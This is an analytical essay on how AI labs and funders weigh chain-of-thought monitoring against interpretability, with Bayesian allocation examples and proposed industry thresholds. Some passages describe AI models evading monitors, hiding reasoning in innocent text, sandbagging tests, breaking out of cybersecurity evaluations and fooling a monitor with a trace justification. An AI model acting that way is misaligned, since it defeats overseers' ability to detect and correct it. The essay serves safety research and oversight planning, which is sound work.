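OpenAI's dismissals removed three people who knew this subject well, two of whom were the lead authors on the field's agenda paper. But the company's November account of continued evaluation suggests that it didn't stop working on monitorability. Measuring monitorability is a smaller commitment than preserving it, though. The open letter asked companies not to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety, which could mean giving up a more capable or cheaper design.

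### Anthropic's goal for interpretability

Anthropic's clearest statement of strategy favours studying model internals. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which described a race between understanding models and making them more capable. He said that Anthropic was investing more in interpretability and aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also urged other companies to invest more in it.

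Anthropic's goal is unusual in having a target date, but it will be hard to tell whether the company has met it. When researchers find no problems in a model's internals, they can't tell how many they missed, so they would have to measure success on problems they plant themselves, as in the audit of the model with a hidden objective. Success would be encouraging, but planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

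Anthropic's assessments of new models show that the investment has had practical results. Astral Codex Ten's glossary of techniques is based on another writer's list, which follows the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A glossary would be of little use unless Anthropic had used a fair number of these techniques in its safety assessment. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, are already worth using in audits before release. It recommends them for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then check in other ways, since the descriptions often invent specific details and take a lot of compute to generate.

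Probes also help protect Anthropic's models from misuse. A January 2026 issue of the same newsletter compares the company's system with Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's system reads activations from every layer and checks the whole exchange, while DeepMind's reads one middle layer and checks only the request. Anthropic's is meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction, and DeepMind's to block help with cyberattacks, which the newsletter describes as the harder problem. Neither system addresses a misaligned model that learns to evade its probes.

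Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents relies much more on text. An automated system reviews transcripts after the event, using models weaker than those it monitors, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which cites the company's August risk report. Anthropic says that its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentages. It reviews only 0.2% of some traffic, including the traffic in which its models broke out of cybersecurity evaluations.

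When METR examined an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, it found that a monitor that could read the model's trace flagged about 1% of the model's actions, while one without access to the trace flagged about 50%. The trace apparently contained a justification that the first monitor accepted. This is one incident, and traces nearly always helped in OpenAI's evaluations. But it gives companies a reason to keep a second monitor that sees only actions, which costs little and doesn't require progress in interpretability.

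Anthropic's leadership emphasises model internals and its release audits use them, but its everyday monitoring of agents depends heavily on transcripts. These approaches are compatible because reading activations is easier to organise for a careful audit of one model than for all of a company's traffic. A strategy essay is therefore a poor guide to what a company relies on from day to day.

Anthropic has also changed how it treats traces. While still at OpenAI, Korbak commented that the controllability of Claude models had apparently dropped a lot once Anthropic stopped optimising their traces, which he dated to the 4.5 generation. This suggests that Anthropic was deliberately trying to preserve traces. In later accidents, graders saw traces during training, which suggests that the company had trouble carrying out the policy.

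### Google DeepMind's change of goals

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering, a change it publicly attributed in part to disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team also argued that researchers need regular evidence of whether they are making progress, which they can get by testing methods on practical tasks.

The team chose projects by asking how they might help with advanced AI. It wants to distinguish scheming from confusion and to make other safety methods work better, for example by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. The team cites work that did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adding a direction to the model's activations. It also wants to help stop models from taking seriously harmful actions and to use internals to influence what a model learns.

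For monitoring, the team proposed using probes that need little compute as the first layer and having an agent investigate the cases they flag. OpenAI described a system with both features about eleven months later. This may be a coincidence, because any company with a lot of traffic has a reason to run the least compute-intensive check first. Still, it suggests that the pragmatic programme was working on something developers would soon want.

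The team also concedes that internals methods have a limited comparative advantage in AI control, and that using them to steer training competes with the simpler option of getting better data.

The change drew criticism from people who still want full explanations. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that goal in December 2025. He argued, roughly, that a method that works on today's models may fail without warning on later ones, while an explanation of the mechanism would help researchers predict behaviour they haven't tested. This is a fair objection to judging every project by its immediate use, but a less persuasive reason to devote most of a laboratory's work on internals to full explanations, unless there are signs that such explanations are becoming achievable. Views can also differ within a laboratory, as Gao was working on full explanations at a company whose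 main focus was reading traces.

The team kept studying model internals through these changes, working on probes and on finding what caused particular behaviours. Its headcount might have been the same before and after, although much of the work had changed.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's control programme published a plan that treats agents as possible insider threats, as a company might treat a disloyal employee. The plan proposes to measure monitoring by how much activity is covered, how well problems are detected and how quickly people respond. Diario TI reports that a prototype reviewed about a million completed coding tasks and became the basis for a live monitor of an agent called Gemini Spark. Most of what it flagged came from misunderstanding or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. DeepMind warns that reading traces will no longer be enough if models learn to hide their reasoning.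 Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system like those METR has carried out at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Public and industry bodies

The UK AI Security Institute helped start the current work on traces and has continued it. The institute lists the agenda paper under its control research, which is another reason not to trust headings when counting effort. Its later tests of Astra and its study of how often models mention cheating are also relevant to whether monitors can rely on traces. Researchers also move between these organisations. Wang signed the agenda paper as a member of the institute and later worked on the same problem at OpenAI.

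In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief that turned much of that paper into advice for industry. The Forum asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature and to use monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. A developer might, for instance, reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its trace much harder to read.

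The brief also declines to recommend publishing raw traces, because public attention could push developers to make them look presentable. This is a sensible way to protect the traces, but it means more of the evidence about monitorability has to come from companies with an interest in the result.

Most of the Forum's advice applies only when other things are equal. The Forum doesn't specify how much loss of monitorability a given gain in capability could justify. OpenAI could therefore adopt recurrent depth eight months later and quote the brief to argue that it had weighed the loss, while a critic could quote the same brief to argue that OpenAI had ignored the recommendation.

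### What funders asked for

Funders disclose more about money than laboratories do, because a call for proposals usually states a sum. The call describes what the funder would pay for, but how the money is finally divided depends on who applies and which applications are good.

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving later that year, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The call's 21 research areas included work on both model internals and reasoning traces. Among them were activation monitoring and other applications of internals methods, encoded reasoning (where a model's text carries a meaning that readers can't see), and ways to make models put more of their reasoning into words.

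In the same month, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects through a programme on the science of AI safety. It also partnered in the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million. The fund's topics included interpretability, empirical work on monitoring, complexity theory, learning theory and economics.

| Funder | Date | Initial sum | Topics |
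|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | February 2025 | About $40 million | 21 areas, including activation monitoring, encoded reasoning and reasoning in words |
| Schmidt Sciences | February 2025 | $10 million | The science of AI safety |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million | Interpretability, monitoring, and theory from several fields |

The sums in the table don't show how funding was divided between traces and internals, because none of them was reserved for either. Adding them up could also count some money twice, since Schmidt Sciences supported the Alignment Project as well as its own programme.

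Access probably affects where such grants go. Outsiders can't study how a developer's secret training methods affect a frontier model's traces. A funder that wants to spend more on preserving traces could therefore find that the most useful projects need a laboratory's cooperation, which money alone may not secure. If grants went mostly to research on internals, that might reflect what outsiders can do rather than what the funder considers most important.

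### Documented changes and inferred ones

The evidence shows several changes in what organisations say and use, but is much weaker on how they divide their researchers.

| Organisation | Documented change | Tempting inference | Why it doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its leaders say that traces are becoming less reliable, and probes screen its internal traffic | It has moved researchers from traces to internals | Work on traces continues, and probes may have been added to save computing |
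| Anthropic | It set a 2027 goal for interpretability and uses internals in release audits | Internals get most of its alignment effort | Its monitoring of agents still relies heavily on transcripts |
| Google DeepMind | Its interpretability team gave up near-complete explanation as its main aim | It has reduced its work on internals | The team changed its projects, and need not have shrunk |
| UK AISI and the Frontier Model Forum | They helped to make monitorability a subject of evaluation and industry advice | Developers will preserve traces | The Forum's advice is conditional, and Astra's traces got worse after it appeared |
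| Funders | Open Philanthropy's call named both kinds of research | The two received similar amounts | A list of topics doesn't show which grants followed |

The best-supported change across the three laboratories is that probes went from research to regular use. In January 2026, the documented uses of probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were against misuse by customers. By October, OpenAI was also using probes to look for misalignment in its own agents. This is a harder task, and OpenAI hadn't yet established how well probes worked for it.

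Diario TI concludes that all three laboratories still depend largely on reading traces, and all three warn that this could become less effective. They may depend on traces because they consider them the better method, or only because a language model able to read them was already available when they needed a monitor. Even approximate headcounts for each kind of research would help to distinguish these explanations, and a laboratory could publish them without revealing anything about how its models work.

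## Which observations should change the split

Each laboratory has to decide when to change how it divides its researchers, and much of the news about AI reasoning shouldn't affect that decision. An observation is evidence about the trajectory only if it is more likely on some trajectories than on others. Suppose the next version of the invoice agent fixes rounding errors faster. That could happen whether it reasons in readable text or in its activations, so the laboratory shouldn't change its forecast. But if the agent fixes them just as well with its trace switched off, that is evidence that it doesn't depend on written reasoning.

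The split can change without new evidence about how future agents will reason, because a method may become easier or harder to improve. In the allocation formula, evidence about the trajectory changes p, the probability that legible deliberation governs the decisions that matter, while evidence about how easily the methods can be improved changes the productivities a, b and c. With p at 0.7, a at 1 and c at zero, a technique that raises b from 0.5 to 1 lowers the trace share from 82% to 70%.

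A monitorability score falls when agents write down less of their reasoning and rises when the monitor improves. If a developer introduces a new agent and a stronger monitor in the same month, an unchanged score could hide a serious decline in the traces. Running the old monitor on the new agent would reveal the decline, and running the new monitor on the old agent would show how much the monitor had improved.

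### Updating on a warning sign

Suppose a laboratory starts with p at 0.7 and watches for a warning sign that has a probability of 0.2 if legible deliberation governs and 0.8 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

- If the sign appears, p = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37
- If it doesn't appear, p = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.90

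The simplest allocation rule sets the trace share equal to p, so the share changes by the same amount as p. A laboratory with seven of its ten researchers on traces would cut that number to about four if the sign appeared and raise it to nine if it didn't.

The same model can be used to calculate the value of knowing whether the sign appears before deciding on the split. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, a laboratory that follows the rule gets an expected value of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −0.61 at the original p, −0.66 if the sign appears and −0.32 if it doesn't. The sign has a 38% chance of appearing, so the expected value with the information is 0.38 × (−0.66) + 0.62 × (−0.32), or about −0.45. The information is therefore worth about 0.16, the difference between −0.45 and −0.61.

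In these log units, 0.16 is equivalent to an 18% larger budget, so a laboratory could devote up to about 15% of its effort to looking for the sign and still benefit overall. If the two probabilities were 0.5 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the information would be worth only about 0.004, too little to justify much effort.

The value also depends on when the sign arrives. If half the effort has already been divided 70/30, the laboratory can correct most of the imbalance with the other half, and the value is still almost 0.16. If 90% has been divided that way, the value is about 0.05. These figures assume that researchers can switch without retraining and that late work is as useful as early work, so real delays probably reduce the value more.

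Signs that share a cause shouldn't count twice. One sign of this strength lowers p from 0.7 to 0.37, and a second, independent sign would lower it to 0.13. But if the second sign always accompanies the first, p should stay at 0.37. This matters for Astra because OpenAI found that no-trace capability and controllability rise together across generations of models. A forecaster who chose 0.7 after reading about Astra also shouldn't lower it because of Astra.

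### Four signals about how systems reason

The table lists six candidate signals, of which the last two are about methods.

| Observation | Effect on trace share | Who can measure it | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-trace capability grows unusually fast | Lower | Developers, and outsiders who can switch reasoning off | During pretraining |
| Controllability rises at the same trace length | Slightly lower | Developers, and outsiders where traces are visible | During reinforcement learning |
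| Serial depth per token rises sharply | Lower | Developers, and assessors who can read the code | Before training |
| Monitorability falls on tasks that need reasoning | Usually much lower | Developers, and outsiders where traces are visible | Once a trained model exists |
| Research makes probes more accurate on new kinds of input | Lower | Anyone with the weights and labelled cases | At any time, but only for existing models |
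| Internals help auditors find planted objectives | Lower | Anyone who can train a suitable model | After a full audit |

A jump in how well models solve problems without a written reasoning trace could come from leaked test questions or a badly designed test rather than a real gain. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) explains that a test overestimates this ability if the model can reason inside its answer, so researchers might limit the answer to a single letter. The test can also underestimate the ability, either because the model deliberately does badly or because it lacks extra token positions to compute in. Schulz suggests supplying meaningless filler tokens, and even training the model to use them, to find the most it could do.

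He also proposes a test of whether a task needs a trace. Researchers collect answers that a model reached by reasoning, then fine-tune a model on the questions and answers without the reasoning. If the model can't learn the task this way, that is evidence that the written steps were necessary.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the length of the horizon. Schulz wants to use traces in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The case would claim first that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its trace, and second that a monitor would catch it reasoning towards one. A longer horizon on competition mathematics doesn't by itself refute the first claim. Repeating dangerous-capability tests without a trace would be a better signal, because it would show whether the model still needs to write anything to do the harm in question.

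Developers could see early signs that a model will reason better without a trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity are better at this. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers can track it throughout pretraining. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a trace.

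**Controllability.** Better control over a trace could simply mean that the model follows instructions better, which is likely on any trajectory.

Forecasts of controllability are also unreliable. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that further training after pretraining reduced controllability, but the November study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase it. OpenAI calls controllability and no-trace capability imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from the two together that models will become harder to monitor as they scale.

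**Serial depth.** A developer chooses the maximum number of layers a token can pass through, so it knows this number before training. The number limits how much serial computation the network can do without writing a reasoning trace, but the network may not use all of it. A modest rise is therefore weaker evidence for changing the split than a rise in what the model can do without a trace. A rise from hundreds of layers to thousands would be much stronger evidence, since few developers would pay for that much computation unless the model used it.

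The public learned about Astra's looped layers from a news report. But Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers to report such changes in their 2025 paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. A company could publish a model's maximum depth per token without explaining the rest of the design.

Outside assessors could check the figure. According to Zvi, the organisations assessing OpenAI from the inside can get source code and model checkpoints where their work requires them. They are less likely to hear about plans for a deeper successor. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees.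 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

**Monitorability on tasks that need reasoning.** This observation is the most informative of the four. If legible deliberation governs a model's behavior, monitors should keep working wherever the model has to write out its steps, and a failure would be very surprising. Astra hasn't shown such a failure. OpenAI found no sign that it hides reasoning in unrelated text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A laboratory that lowered p because of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning should therefore raise it somewhat in light of these findings.

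An absence of observed failures should change the split only to the extent that the tests would have revealed a failure. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added that such an absence doesn't establish reliability across settings. A model that recognised a test might also conceal its ability to encode its reasoning.

A graded test could give earlier warning than a pass/fail test. Schulz recommends one by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help to evade a monitor. They described the monitoring, suggested strategies, provided private space for planning, used an automated search for better strategies, and finally trained the models against the monitor. With enough of that training, the models evaded the monitor completely. If a new model could evade the monitor after reading a prompt, when its predecessor had needed training, that would be a warning even if neither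 model evaded monitors in ordinary use.

Researchers would still need to diagnose a failure on these tasks before changing the split. Schulz asks whether a reader can tell that the trace contains something they don't understand, and whether they would understand it if the model explained it as clearly as possible. If both answers are yes, the model's language has drifted, and a second model trained to translate it might restore monitoring. That calls for more trace research. If the reader can't tell, the model is hiding its reasoning in innocent text, and internals methods become more valuable. If the reader wouldn't understand even a clear explanation, both methods may fail, and the better response is to limit what the agent can do.

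In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the scoring code for its evaluation suite, so outsiders can run much of it on models with visible traces. For OpenAI's models, the first detailed outside evidence may come from Apollo Research's assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

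### Two signals about methods

Probe accuracy on unfamiliar inputs mainly affects b and c. Accuracy alone doesn't justify moving researchers, because the formula depends on what further research would add. Another year of work can't add much to a probe that already catches 99% of disguised attacks, but it might well be worthwhile if one year's work raised the rate from 60% to 80%.

An apparent improvement could also arise because the "new" inputs resemble the training examples, or because the probe uses information that a text monitor could have found more easily. A laboratory should therefore choose the test inputs before it builds the probe and run a text monitor on the same inputs. Even if the improvement is real, a probe that works on today's networks could fail on one that runs its layers fifty times, so this early evidence may no longer apply when the laboratory needs it.

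Testing auditors on models with planted objectives can provide an estimate of how often they miss a problem, which a clean reading of a model's internals can't. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective, and auditors find eight out of ten planted ones and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a model has a hidden objective falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. But if auditors would find only three in ten objectives that arise by accident, the chance is still about 7%. The planted objectives therefore need to include some that models learned by trial and error, without reading any description of them.

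These audits should also compare teams that have access to internals with teams that don't. If both do equally well, their success may come from reading transcripts or searching the training data, and b should stay where it is. If an audit uncovered an objective nobody had planted, that would also bear on the trajectory, because it would be evidence that training produces dispositions that matter.

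### Why easy tasks provide weak evidence

The most common evidence against relying on traces is that a model used a simple hint without mentioning it. This shouldn't change p much, because models that write out their hard reasoning also omit simple hints. Suppose the chance of such an omission is 0.7 if legible deliberation governs and 0.8 if it doesn't. Seeing one lowers p from 0.70 to 0.67. Now suppose a model uses a clue that it can't decipher without a trace, yet its trace doesn't show the steps. If the chance of that is 0.02 when legible deliberation governs and 0.2 when it doesn't, p falls from 0.70 to 0.19.

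METR almost never saw the second kind of omission. Schulz accepts the first kind in his safety case. Irrelevant or invented reasoning does no harm there as long as the model can't reach a dangerous result without writing something the monitor would catch.

An easy omission is still strong evidence about easy misbehaviour, such as altering a test. If most important decisions are that easy, the two chances in the first example should be further apart and p should fall further.

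### Thresholds set in advance

A laboratory would do better to write down, before it sees the evidence, which results would move how many researchers from one area to the other. If it decides what the results mean only afterwards, it can explain almost any of them away. Astra's maths result might reflect leaked questions, its traces might be less informative because they are shorter, and its control might reflect better instruction-following. Each explanation is reasonable, but a laboratory could accept all of them and never reassign anyone.

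Astra's system card states that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but, as Gizmodo notes, it doesn't explain how the company would define that limit. Without a test and a numerical threshold, neither OpenAI's staff nor outsiders can tell whether a new model has crossed the limit.

Schulz's prediction markets come closer to usable thresholds. People trade on whether an event will happen, and the price estimates its probability. Schulz set up seven in 2025, with dates from January 2026 to 2030. Two cover when some or all of the best models will stop being reasoning models, and two cover when some or all of the best reasoning models will use "neuralese", reasoning in activations that never have to become tokens. The other three cover when someone will demonstrate drifting language, steganography or alien concepts in a leading model's trace. In those three,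 the behaviour counts only if it improves the model's performance and occurs by default, not because researchers deliberately trained it.

Astra shows how hard it is to word such a question. Schulz's general definition of neuralese requires that activations can pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token, so a model limited to two loops doesn't qualify. But he also gives as an example any model that writes tokens and feeds activations back into earlier layers, as Astra reportedly does. A network with a fixed 50 loops would be just as hard to classify, though far worse for monitoring. A threshold stated in layers per token would avoid this problem.

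The markets also don't forecast p directly. A model that reasons entirely in activations still counts as a reasoning model under Schulz's definition, so the first two markets could show no change even as traces disappear. The steganography market requires somebody to demonstrate hidden reasoning, so a model that hides its reasoning well enough to avoid detection would look the same as an honest one. None of the seven markets measures how much behaviour depends on dispositions.

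### Proposed limits for the whole industry

In September, Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. On 22 November 2026, he proposed a way to measure progress towards them. Developers would agree not to pass a threshold based on perplexity and other measurements until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance with a successor to trace monitors.

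The figures he published are for log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(correct token)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and P is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports values of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, a probability of about 50%.

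Perplexity is attractive as an early warning because it can be measured before a model has learned to reason at length, and OpenAI has linked it to what a model can do without a reasoning trace. It is harder to use as a common limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while the second has 0.72 and seems much closer to the limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

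Other problems would remain. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and that reasoning traces make models more capable without lowering perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. The Vanguard USA found no mention of another developer agreeing to the plan.

A week later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the first industry-wide threshold focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This threshold is closer to what matters than perplexity, but "reliably" needs a definition. A rule like the invoice company's, which allows less than 2% of tampering to get through, would work if combined with an agreed set of cases and a limit on false alarms.

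A threshold for halting development should be harder to reach than one for reassigning researchers. If a laboratory moves three people by mistake, it loses some months of work, but it could lose far more by halting by mistake. Reassigned researchers also need time to become useful, so the laboratory should move them well before it expects to have to halt.

### When the response changes the forecast

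Developers partly choose the trajectory, which the calculation has so far ignored. Suppose the warning sign appears and p would fall to 0.37 if nobody reacted. If there is also a 50% chance that the sign leads developers to agree on limits that restore p to 0.7, then p should be about 0.53. A laboratory that immediately moved its researchers off traces could make this agreement less likely, and so help cause the outcome it had forecast.

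This is a good objection to updating mechanically, but signals are still useful. A laboratory therefore needs two forecasts, one if it works to preserve traces and one if it doesn't. The gap between them, not p itself, measures the value of preservation. Market prices don't provide that gap because they already include traders' guesses about how developers will respond.

How far a rise in what models can do without a reasoning trace should lower p depends on the cause. A rise from better pretraining should lower p more than an equal rise from looped layers, because developers could reverse the effect of looped layers more easily.

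Schulz describes a technique, trusted KV caching, that might widen the gap. When a transformer writes a token, attention reads stored numbers (keys and values) from earlier positions. Schulz would have a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning, compute those numbers, while the model in training chooses the tokens. The trained model could then build on its earlier reasoning only through text that the older copy can also interpret, which would make it harder to give words private meanings. The technique needs extra computing, and Schulz accepts that a model might still decode a hidden message at a single position. It also wouldn't stop a model from solving a task before it writes anything.

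Commitments can also be signals. A promise to preserve monitorability is weak evidence if a company would make it on any trajectory, and OpenAI had already committed to preserving monitorability when Astra's declined. Rejecting a cheaper architecture because its traces were harder to read would be much stronger evidence, since few companies would do that unless they meant to keep relying on traces.
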